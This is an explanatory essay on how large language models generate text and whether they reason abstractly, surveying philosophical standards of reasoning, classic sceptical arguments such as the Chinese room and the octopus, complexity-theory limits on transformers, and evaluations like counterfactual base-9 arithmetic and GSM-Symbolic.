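# Text Generation and Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models, and How Their Capabilities Are Judged

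## What do "generating output" and "abstract reasoning" mean?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to assign probabilities to what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models can write essays and working programs, pass professional exams and prove theorems, but people disagree sharply about how they do it. Some think the models reason with general concepts, while others think they do something shallower, matching patterns from their training text in a way that happens to give the right result much of the time. Some of the dispute is about facts concerning the models, but much of it arises because philosophers use the word "reasoning" for quite different things.

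### From probabilities to text

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to lower the loss −log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) for the token that came next in the training text. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which each token's internal representation (a long list of numbers) incorporates information from the tokens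 around it. For example, the representation of "it" can incorporate information from the noun it refers to.

Generating output means repeatedly choosing a token using the network's probabilities, appending it to the input and running the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. The software around the network can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent become roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the particular samples drawn from it. Because samples vary, the same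 model can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next with no change in its weights.

### Post-training, reasoning models and agents

After next-token training, a model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on example conversations, then on human rankings of its answers, and increasingly on problems whose answers a program can check. Lin points out that this post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though people sometimes picture it as a filter added to a neutral core.

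How much reinforcement learning can add depends on what the model could already do. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives a clear example. The researchers trained a model on multiplication problems, only a minority of which (10 or 25 per cent, in two of the settings) included the grade-school working, while the rest gave only the question and the answer. After next-token training, the model's accuracy was about zero when the software always took the most probable token. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised it to 100 per cent. But when the researchers sampled at random instead, accuracy in some runs had already reached about the share of worked examples in the data before reinforcement learning. So the model probably already had the ability, in the minority of samples that included the working, and reinforcement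 learning made those samples the norm.

Text of this kind, which a model writes before its final answer, is a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one whose developers have trained it to write a long one; OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example. The extra text helps for a fairly simple reason. A single run of the network passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another, whereas written tokens go back in as input and later runs can build on them. The effect on arithmetic is large. In tests that *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports, GPT-5 got 14.2 per cent of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with minimal reasoning and 97.8 per cent with maximal reasoning. (Whether the written steps are the ones that produce the answer is another matter.)

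Developers can also let a model use tools. The surrounding software treats some of the model's output as a command, such as a program to run or a search to make, carries it out, and adds the result to the next input. A model in such a loop is called an agent. Tool use makes a model's abilities harder to judge. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier on adding pairs of random numbers, from one to a hundred digits long. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, and most models made a noticeable share of errors by 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could execute code. It wrote an ordinary computer program to do the adding, which is a real skill but a different one from being able to add.

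### Three standards for reasoning

Millière and Buckner arrange philosophical accounts of reasoning from demanding to permissive, and a model's standing changes a great deal along the way.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the most demanding account. Under his "taking condition", a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. For example, someone who believes that it rained last night, and concludes that the ground is wet, treats the rain as a reason. The condition is meant to separate inference from cases where one belief merely causes another, and it explains why we hold people responsible for reasoning badly. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) notes that Boghossian denies the condition requires thoughts about one's own thoughts. Still, a model could meet it only by having something like beliefs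 and treating some of them as grounds for others. Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs. If they have none, they do not reason in this sense, however good their proofs are. Critics reply that the condition makes reasoning too intellectual, since it also seems to exclude animals and much of what people work out unconsciously.

A less demanding standard requires a certain kind of computation but not beliefs. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls a step content-specific if it is reliable only because of the particular things its input and output represent. For example, an image classifier labels certain pixel patterns "train" because those patterns tend to come from pictures of trains, and this step is little help in recognizing cherries. A language model's learned step from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat" is also content-specific.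 Shea contrasts such steps with the inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies", which works whatever the subject matter and is just as reliable for salmon and swimming. According to Shea, neural networks can learn such general procedures without anyone building them in by hand.

"Abstract reasoning" means reaching a conclusion by content-independent rules or concepts, which apply in the same way whatever the topic. Such reasoning can still be wrong. Gottlieb and colleagues mention the fallacy of affirming the consequent (if it rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it rained), which follows a general rule that is invalid. People would fail a standard that required content never to interfere. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) stresses how far human performance on logic problems depends on what the problems are about, and people are known to accept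 an invalid argument more readily when they find its conclusion believable. It is therefore more sensible to ask whether a system has a content-independent procedure and uses it with some regularity.

Cameron Buckner has proposed a minimum standard for reasoning that does not require logical rules either. He gives the example of lions that normally avoid hunting giraffes, because a giraffe's kick is dangerous, but have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who sees one groups the scene with similar earlier ones and acts on that, without needing sentence-like premises. The corresponding requirement for a language model is that its internal steps follow generalisable procedures sensitive to the problem's structure, rather than only recalling memorised pairs of input and output.

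A system can fail the taking condition and still meet this minimal standard. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that researchers trained to trace variables through short programs (if a = 5, b = a and c = b, what is c?). It learned a mechanism that follows the chain whatever the names and values. Few people would say it has beliefs, let alone that it takes a = 5 as a reason for anything. Yet it easily satisfies Buckner's bound, and arguably Shea's standard too. For large models trained on ordinary text, Millière and Buckner find the case for reasoning "somewhat tenuous" on the belief-based accounts and increasingly suggestive on the computational ones, whose requirement they think transformers can meet in principle, if not in practice.

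Not everyone accepts this division. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish inference from association by what can change a transition between thoughts. A good counterargument can change an inference, but only non-rational interventions can change an association. They think that models, if they think at all, only associate. On Buckner's view, however, inference is a refined form of association, so their conclusion would not by itself put models below the minimal standard. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) goes further and argues that "reasoning" in a language model is not meaningfully separate from statistical inference, since the model simply maps a context to probabilities for what follows. This describes the mapping fairly, but a lookup table and a general procedure can produce the same mapping over any finite set of questions, and Shea's distinction concerns which of the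 two the model uses.

Understanding is different from reasoning. A student can work through a valid derivation without knowing what the symbols mean, and can understand a sentence without inferring anything from it. Whether the system is conscious, meaning that it has any experience, is a separate question from both. None of the three standards mentions experience, and Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious.

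### Performance, competence and 17 × 24

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, a system's score on a task, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Buckner treat a score as evidence of competence that further facts can overturn in either direction. A model may do well because the test questions were in its training text, or because it relies on a shortcut, a surface pattern that happens to match the right answers on the test. It may also do badly for reasons that have little to do with the ability, just as a person who knows long multiplication will still make mistakes when doing it without paper.

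A model can produce the same output, 408, for 17 × 24 in at least three ways. Its weights may simply store the product, as most adults store 7 × 8. It may combine two partial results: 17 × 24 is a little more than 16 × 25 = 400, and the answer ends in 8 because 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves 408. Or it may do long multiplication, with 17 × 4 = 68, 17 × 20 = 340 and 68 + 340 = 408. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) cites work by Lindsey and colleagues that found something very like the second method for addition, with one pathway in a model estimating the rough size of the result and another producing the exact final digit.

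Recalling a stored product meets none of the three standards for reasoning. Combining an estimate with the last digit plausibly meets the minimal one, because it uses structure that carries over to other numbers. Long multiplication does too, and it is also content-independent. Even then, it remains open whether the model takes 68 and 340 to support 408, in Boghossian's sense.

New cases help to tell the routes apart, because each should fail differently. A memorised table needs only about 4,000 entries to cover every distinct pair of two-digit numbers, but about four billion for five-digit ones. Estimation puts 4,317 × 2,864 near 12.4 million, and the last digits show that the answer ends in 8, but neither gives the digits in between. Long multiplication should keep working, though with more errors as the number of steps grows. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) applies the same logic to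 sums, where correct answers on arbitrary numbers suggest an algorithm and systematic errors suggest shortcuts or memorised examples.

Models' results on multiplication are hard to fit to a single explanation. Most models get over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications right with no written reasoning, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), while frontier models can't do five-digit ones unless they write out their working. There are about 400,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and most of them probably don't appear often in ordinary text, so memorisation alone seems unlikely to explain the first result. The second could mean that the models have no general procedure, but it could equally mean that they have one that needs more steps than a single run of the network allows.

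Even correct answers on new cases cannot prove which rule a system follows. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) takes this argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they fit equally well with "quus", a function that matches addition below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite list of correct answers can rule out every such alternative. The argument applies equally to people, so it cannot show that models in particular lack the rule. In practice, testers can use it to decide where to look, which is beyond the range of the training examples. A system that has the rule but has limited memory or precision should get gradually worse on longer numbers. The models tested in the paper scored nearly perfectly on addition at the lengths they had trained on, but their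 accuracy collapsed on longer numbers.

The alternative is to alter the model's written working or inspect its internal state. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, had three small models write out long multiplication for two-digit problems, then changed one of the partial products before the model reached the sum. In the example above, that would mean changing 68 to 71. If the model then writes 411, it is adding the written numbers. If it still writes 408, it got the answer some other way. The researchers used these trials to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state, and applied it to new problems. The written sum was coherent but the answer did not come from it in 23.6 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B, 15.8 per cent for Gemma2-9B and 7.9 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. The sum was coherent and the answer did come from it in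 58.4, 54.4 and 12.2 per cent respectively. So the same model uses its written steps to multiply on some problems but not on others. Hong and colleagues call the other method direct recall, but their test only shows that the answer did not depend on the written steps, which would also be true if the model combined an estimate with a correct last digit.

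## Does training on next-token prediction rule out reasoning?

Some critics think the way a language model is trained is enough to show that it does not reason, without any testing. They argue that because developers train the network to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does, and its answers merely resemble the products of thought. Most of the arguments for this view are older than ChatGPT, and a couple were originally about computers in general. Their conclusions vary greatly in strength, from the claim that good output does not guarantee understanding or reasoning, which hardly anyone now disputes, to the claim that a system trained this way has neither, whatever it writes.

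### Two machines that answer without understanding

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind, the Chinese room, in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes, follows the rules to copy out other shapes, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle does everything a computer would do if it ran the rulebook as a program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because programs work on the form of symbols, and form does not determine what the symbols mean.

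The standard objection is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the objection reply that his head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese but cannot express that understanding in English. Philosophers' intuitions about this still differ after more than forty years of discussion.

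Even if Searle's argument is right, it has little to do with next-token prediction. It applies to every program, including one that simulates a human brain neuron by neuron, so it gives no reason to think worse of language models than of other software. It is also about understanding rather than reasoning. The rulebook could contain general procedures for working out what follows from a set of statements, and Searle would then carry them out correctly without knowing what the statements were about. The room could therefore reason by Shea's standard of content-independent steps, but not by Boghossian's, since nobody in the room takes the premises to support the conclusion.

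Ned Block's 1981 machine has no general procedures, only a store of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the way this one has and prints the next line. It could talk intelligently for an hour, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster. He was arguing that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on its behaviour, and the example makes that point very well.

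This argument applies to language models only if they work like Block's machine, which they cannot literally do. If only ten tokens were sensible at each point in a conversation, a conversation of 100 tokens would have 10¹⁰⁰ versions, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that even a model that only copied passages would have to choose the right one for a new question, which is itself a hard inference problem. Copying avoids this problem only when the question and the reply already appear together in the training text.

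A more careful sceptical position is that models fill in the gaps between memorised examples and fail on problems unlike those examples. This may be true of some models on some tasks, but it is a hypothesis about trained models, and Block's thought experiment gives no evidence for it.

### The octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand an utterance is to recover i from e. Intentions are usually about something outside language, such as a coconut or a wish to be rescued, and Bender and Koller argued that training on text alone supplies the expressions without the intentions.

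They illustrated this with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen land, but it is superb at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can send the sort of praise that B used to send. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

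The story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that a system trained on text will fail when a situation is new enough. The prediction has done badly. Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its replies were useless. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay that tries to sort out this family of arguments, recalls another of their examples, in which completing "Three plus five equals" was supposed to be beyond any pure language model. Current models handle both easily, but they have advantages over the octopus. It learned only from two castaways' conversation, while a modern model has been trained on trillions of words, no doubt including advice about bears. Its developers have also trained it in other ways, so it is no longer a "pure" language model in Bender and Koller's sense.

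Bender and Koller could still defend their claim about meaning by saying that a helpful reply from the octopus would mean nothing to the octopus. Millière and Buckner set out two theories of meaning on which this may be wrong. In one, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam held that words refer to things through a chain of use that leads back to the things themselves. A person who knows only that Richard Feynman was some physicist still refers to Feynman by using the name. If a model can join such a chain through the text people have written, its word "coconut" refers to coconuts, and the octopus's might too. But Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as others had used it, and it is unclear whether models can intend anything. Some philosophers therefore drop the requirement.

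On the other theory, a word's meaning comes from its inferential relations to other words. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful even though nobody can point at either, and text contains a lot of information about how such words relate to others. Millière and Buckner are not convinced that the statistical relations a model learns amount to inferential ones.

So the octopus argument, unlike Block's, would show that something is absent if its premises were true. Its first premise is one contested theory of meaning. Its second is that text does not carry enough information about the world for a learner to recover it, and the success of later models counts heavily against a strong version of that premise. Bender has also appealed to how babies learn, noting in lecture slides that they can't learn a language from television or radio alone. But a model sees orders of magnitude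 more words than any child does, so this is only weak evidence about what a network can learn from the web.

The octopus would not know what words mean, but it might still learn from the cable traffic to add numbers of any size, without knowing that the islanders were counting coconuts.

### Stochastic parrots in 2021 and 2026

The phrase "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of the paper is about the energy use, bias and undocumented training data of ever larger models. Its famous sentence describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, and "without any reference to meaning". The paper also argues that a model's text has no basis in an intention to communicate, a model of the world,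 or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so.

Salvaggio (2026), who reads this passage line by line with some sympathy, admits that it has an easy rebuttal, since much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio answers that the data keep the form of this activity but lose the intention behind it. Salvaggio finds the denial about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, since a whole industry now uses human ratings to adjust models' replies to an imagined reader. As for the world, Salvaggio thinks a model reflects how people write rather than how things are, and that connecting it to a live train timetable changes little, because the timetable arrives as more text.

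That seems too strict. A dispatcher in a windowless office also learns where the trains are from words on a screen, and the dispatcher's messages are still about trains. The dispatcher has seen trains, though, and the two sides disagree about how much that matters. Researchers can also look inside a network to check the claim that it has no model of the world. In at least one small model, trained on moves in the board game Othello, they have found internal states that track the board.

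Much of the trouble is that people use the phrase to mean different things. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes at least seven claims. One is that a language model is just a Markov chain, a system that chooses each word from a table of how often it followed the previous few. This would rule out most reasoning, but it describes the language models of 2010, not transformers. (Strictly, any model with a fixed context window is a Markov chain, since the next token depends only on what is in the window. But any computer with finite memory is one in the same sense, so we can't infer anything from the label about how a model gets from one state to the next.) Another claim is that models lack some internal operation that reasoning needs, such as working out what would follow if things were different. That could be true, and it would show that the models can't reason, but whoever makes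 the claim has to name the operation and show that it is missing.

A third claim is that reasoning is social. Some philosophers hold that to reason is to give reasons to other people and be answerable for them, and nobody can hold a model to account. This is a respectable view, and no improvement in the models could refute it. It implies that models lack the standing of a reasoner among other reasoners, but not that they are unable to work out what follows from a set of premises. The essay's complaint that critics who lose the argument over one of these claims can move to another without saying so is fair, though a commenter disputes that the 2021 paper was ever meant to make the crude Markov claim.

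Two of the paper's authors returned to the subject in 2026. In March, Margaret Mitchell published a post titled *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She argues that the metaphor applied to language models, not to AI systems, which include much else. She also says it did not mean that models play back their training text verbatim. They learn statistical representations of language and use them to "parrot" shorter spans that are likely to come next. In her account, the metaphor was meant to name the mistake of concluding that models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. Mitchell is right that this is a bad inference, but its conclusion could still be true. If the metaphor meant only that the inference is bad, it would leave the question of reasoning open, but the phrase "without any reference to meaning" is a much stronger claim.

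Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the terms of the question, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her view, systems that fold proteins, play chess and generate text are separate and purpose-built, and their shared name creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. She also considers human "intelligence" too ill-defined to measure machines against. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, accordingly recommend describing computer systems by what people build them to do or use them for, and avoiding cognitive metaphors.

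This advice has some merit as a caution against loose talk, since saying "the model reasons" can hide a lot of ignorance about what the model is doing. Her point about separate systems applies less well to language models, because a single model now translates, writes programs and proves theorems. Someone who follows the advice strictly can still ask whether a network applies the same procedure to sparrows and to salmon, and the answer depends on what the network does, whatever we call the procedure.

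Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing*, argue more directly from how the models work. They focus on abduction, which means inferring an explanation from evidence. Someone who finds footprints by the window and the laptop gone infers a burglary after considering other explanations, such as a friend having borrowed the laptop. Floridi and colleagues grant that models offer such explanations and often choose between them about as well as people do. They attribute this to the training text, which is full of human explanations, and hold that the underlying process is purely statistical. A model proposes hypotheses but does not test them against reality unless someone attaches other systems to it.

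The remark about testing is fair for a model on its own, but has less force for an agent that runs a program, reads the result and revises its answer. The step from "statistical" to "not reasoning" is weaker. Floridi and colleagues themselves describe Bayesian networks, which only calculate probabilities, as effectively performing inference to the best explanation when they diagnose an illness from its symptoms. If so, working with probabilities cannot disqualify a language model from reasoning. They also point out that a model trained only on astrology would give astrological answers, but so would a person who had read nothing else.

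### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscience gives a different reason for doubt. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought does not depend on it. Certain areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, respond strongly when people read or listen, but weakly or not at all when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language through brain damage, can still do sums, play chess and work out cause and effect. Other people speak fluently despite serious difficulties with reasoning.

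Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this to language models, also in 2024. They distinguished formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" shows formal competence. Working out from a description where the keys must be takes functional competence, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and a sense of what other people know. They judged the models of the time to be very good at formal competence but patchy at functional competence. In an earlier article for The Conversation, *Google's powerful AI spotlights a human cognitive glitch*, Mahowald and Ivanova warned against mistaking fluent expression for fluent thought. They wrote it after a Google engineer decided that the company's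 LaMDA model had a sense of self.

Strong evidence from aphasia shows that fluency and thought can each occur without the other, so good grammar is very poor evidence of reasoning. To conclude that models cannot reason, one must also assume that a network trained on text acquires only what the brain's language areas have. There is little reason to believe this, because text also records the work of the rest of the brain. A person needs more than grammar to write a proof, a chess commentary or a repair manual, and a network may need more than grammar to predict one well. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might need separate parts for language and reasoning, or might develop them in training, and did not claim that the gap between the two abilities was permanent.

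Rothschild draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same systems. He argues that the only AI systems that reason across many subjects are those trained extensively on language, and that systems trained on video or board games have no comparable ability. He attributes this to compression. Language leaves out most of the detail of a scene and keeps the facts people care about, which makes it feasible to predict what comes next. Half a minute of very poor video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes about 3. Rothschild leaves open how far this applies to people, so his view need not contradict the aphasia studies, since people may think without language even if a network learns to think from it. He wrote in 2024, when he could still list logic and mathematics among the models' weak points.

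### What an objective tells us about a mechanism

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that models are trained to predict tokens, therefore only predict tokens, and therefore cannot reason. They argue that it leaves out later training, which rewards other things, such as helpful or correct answers, and wrongly assumes that the training objective completely describes what the system does. The loss function does not constrain how the network arrives at its probabilities, which might come from recalling a memorised phrase or from doing long multiplication.

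Not every argument from training commits this fallacy. Millière and Buckner accept that a network's data and design can limit what it learns, and the octopus argument is at least an attempt to explain how. The fallacy is to say that a model "only" predicts the next token and treat that as enough. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this habit "Justaism". People say that a model is "just" a next-token predictor without specifying which capacity it supposedly lacks or showing that it lacks it. This criticism rightly puts the burden of proof on the people making the claim, though it does not show that models have the capacity.

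In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares models with people. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet someone working on a sum is thinking about neither, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns over a lifetime by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. This can teach it about the world, since knowing about tigers helps it predict what a tiger will do. If people acquire knowledge this way, the objection that a model "was only trained to predict" also applies to people, who can nevertheless think.

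The first half of this argument is persuasive. Evolution selects for reproduction, an even less intellectual goal than predicting text, and it produced mathematicians. The second half depends on a theory of the brain that is still debated, and Alexander grants that the parallel is close but not exact. One difference is that a child can push a cup off the table to see what happens, while a network in its first stage of training learns only from the text it is given. Some critics think that learning about causes requires such experiments. Evolution also produced jellyfish, which shows that a simple objective doesn't always lead to reasoning. The comparison therefore establishes that such an objective can produce reasoning, but not whether next-token prediction has.

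### What predicting well requires

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, argued in 2023 that predicting the next word well can require understanding. He gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To predict that name well, a model has to have understood the story. His argument applies to text more generally, because text is the product of people, situations and facts, and predicting it very well means modelling whatever produced it.

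The mathematics partly supports him. If p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's, the average loss is H(p) + D(p‖q). The first term is the uncertainty that would remain for any predictor. The second measures how far q is from p, and it is zero only if the two are the same. So a model reaches the lowest possible loss only if it gives the right probabilities in every context that occurs, including those where only a deduction would supply them. This can demand more than Sutskever's example suggests, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out the same year. A writer can multiply two large primes and print the product before the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes.

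But the example also shows that real models stop well short of the minimum loss, since no feasible network will learn to factor large numbers by reading. The argument applies to a perfect predictor, whereas training finds an imperfect one and gives it only a weak incentive to learn difficult deductions. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on such a deduction, and that a model without the ability gives the right token a probability of 10 per cent, while a model with it is nearly certain. The ability reduces the loss on that token by −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Averaged over the text, the reduction is 0.00023 per token, when the total loss of a large model is around 2. There are usually easier ways to reduce the loss first. There are also easier ways to guess the murderer than by deduction, such as learning from many detective novels to suspect the character who seemed least likely.

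Another drawback of learning to reason through prediction is that people often reason badly in writing. Where most writers would make a mistake, the objective rewards predicting the mistake. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers addresses both drawbacks, because a model that makes a wrong deduction then gets no reward. Sutskever's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect some reasoning in models that predict very well, and more after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish that any given model reasons on any given question.

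### What one pass can compute

One kind of argument, from complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs), does prove without any tests that a model cannot do certain things. It concerns the network's design rather than its training.

A longer input increases the computation in each layer of a transformer but not the number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that, as a result, a transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in a single pass. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length and each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote.

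Tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. A long list states which two cups to swap at each move, and the task is to find where the ball ends up. A child can solve this by following the ball one swap at a time. A network working in parallel could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for about a thousand swaps and twenty for about a million. This is much faster, but the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers can't use this method once the list is long enough. The proof that no other method works in a fixed number of rounds assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which complexity theorists generally believe.

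The theorem does not explain why models have difficulty multiplying five-digit numbers without written working, because TC⁰ includes multiplication, as well as addition and sorting. A particular network may be too small to multiply such numbers or may never have learned the method. The theorem also concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it does not give the length at which a model with a hundred layers will fail.

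Writing intermediate steps removes most of the restriction. In the cups example, a model can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each run of the network then only has to read the last position and the next swap and write the new position, and a list of a thousand swaps gets a thousand runs.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out in 2024 how much written steps add to what a transformer can do. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial, then under some assumptions about the network's design, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a related result the same year, that a transformer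 of fixed depth can simulate any logic circuit with T gates if it writes T steps. They also trained small transformers on serial tasks, including a version of the cups. Shallow networks did poorly when they had to answer at once but well when they could write out the steps.

A transformer's fixed depth rules out some reasoning if the model has to answer immediately, but not if it can write out intermediate steps first, as reasoning models do. Producing one token at a time makes this writing possible. The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them, or that a model with those weights will get through a thousand steps without an error that makes the later steps wrong.

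## Do correct answers rest on general rules or on surface patterns?

A transformer that writes out its steps could in principle carry out almost any general procedure, but a correct answer does not show whether it used one. To find out, researchers often change the surface details of a task while keeping its structure. A general procedure should still work after such a change, so a large drop in accuracy is evidence that the model relied on surface patterns, as long as the changed task isn't also harder, which is difficult to ensure.

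### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models 11 "counterfactual" tasks, each of which keeps the usual procedure but changes an assumption that normally goes with it. For example, arithmetic normally assumes base 10, but it can also be done in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and writes nine as "10". The method of addition is the one children learn at school, except that we carry at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, we start with 7 + 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. (In base 10, the sum is 25 + 56 = 81.) Adding as if in base 10 would give 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9.

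Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 100 per cent of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 23.4 per cent in base 9. When the prompt told it to think step by step, the figures were 98.2 and 38.6 per cent. It mostly understood the instruction to use base 9, since it could give the next number after a given one in that base about 90 per cent of the time. It also did much better in base 8 (82.3 per cent without written reasoning) and base 16 (63.0) than in base 9 or base 11 (38.4). Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so they are more common in training text. A general method for addition should work about as well in base 9 as in base 8.

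When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy at addition in base 9 rose to 88.4 per cent. A model that had only memorised sums in base 10 could not have done that. GPT-4 seems to have had a more general method, or to have worked one out from the examples, but it didn't use it reliably without help. Results on other tasks were also mixed. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5 per cent of short Python programs, but only 24.8 per cent when the prompt said that lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0. On most tasks the models still did better than chance when the rules were changed, and models that were good at the normal version tended to be better at the changed one too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

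They also admit that some of their changes made the task harder, which can understate a model's ability. A musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. The results can also overstate a model's ability, because nobody knows how much base-9 arithmetic the training data contained.

### School problems with new numbers

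In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of over 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers, making 50 new versions of the 100-question test. They then tested 25 models.

Changing the numbers in the questions affected accuracy more than changing the names, which made little difference. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, scored 87 per cent on the original questions and averaged 79.1 per cent on the new versions. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95.0 and 94.9 per cent. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions were in the models' training data, and that models match new problems to ones they have seen instead of reasoning formally.

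The evidence from changed numbers is weaker than it looks. A model with a true accuracy of 87 per cent could easily score between about 80 and 94 on a set of 100 questions. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that the paper's statistical test ignored this uncertainty, and that the drops are not significant under a more suitable test. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions. They point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the typical new version. However, all the models took the same 100 questions, so they would all have benefited if the original numbers were a little easier to work with. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a 2026 re-evaluation of fairly small, older models, found that for five of them the effect of the new versions disappeared under every prompt tested.

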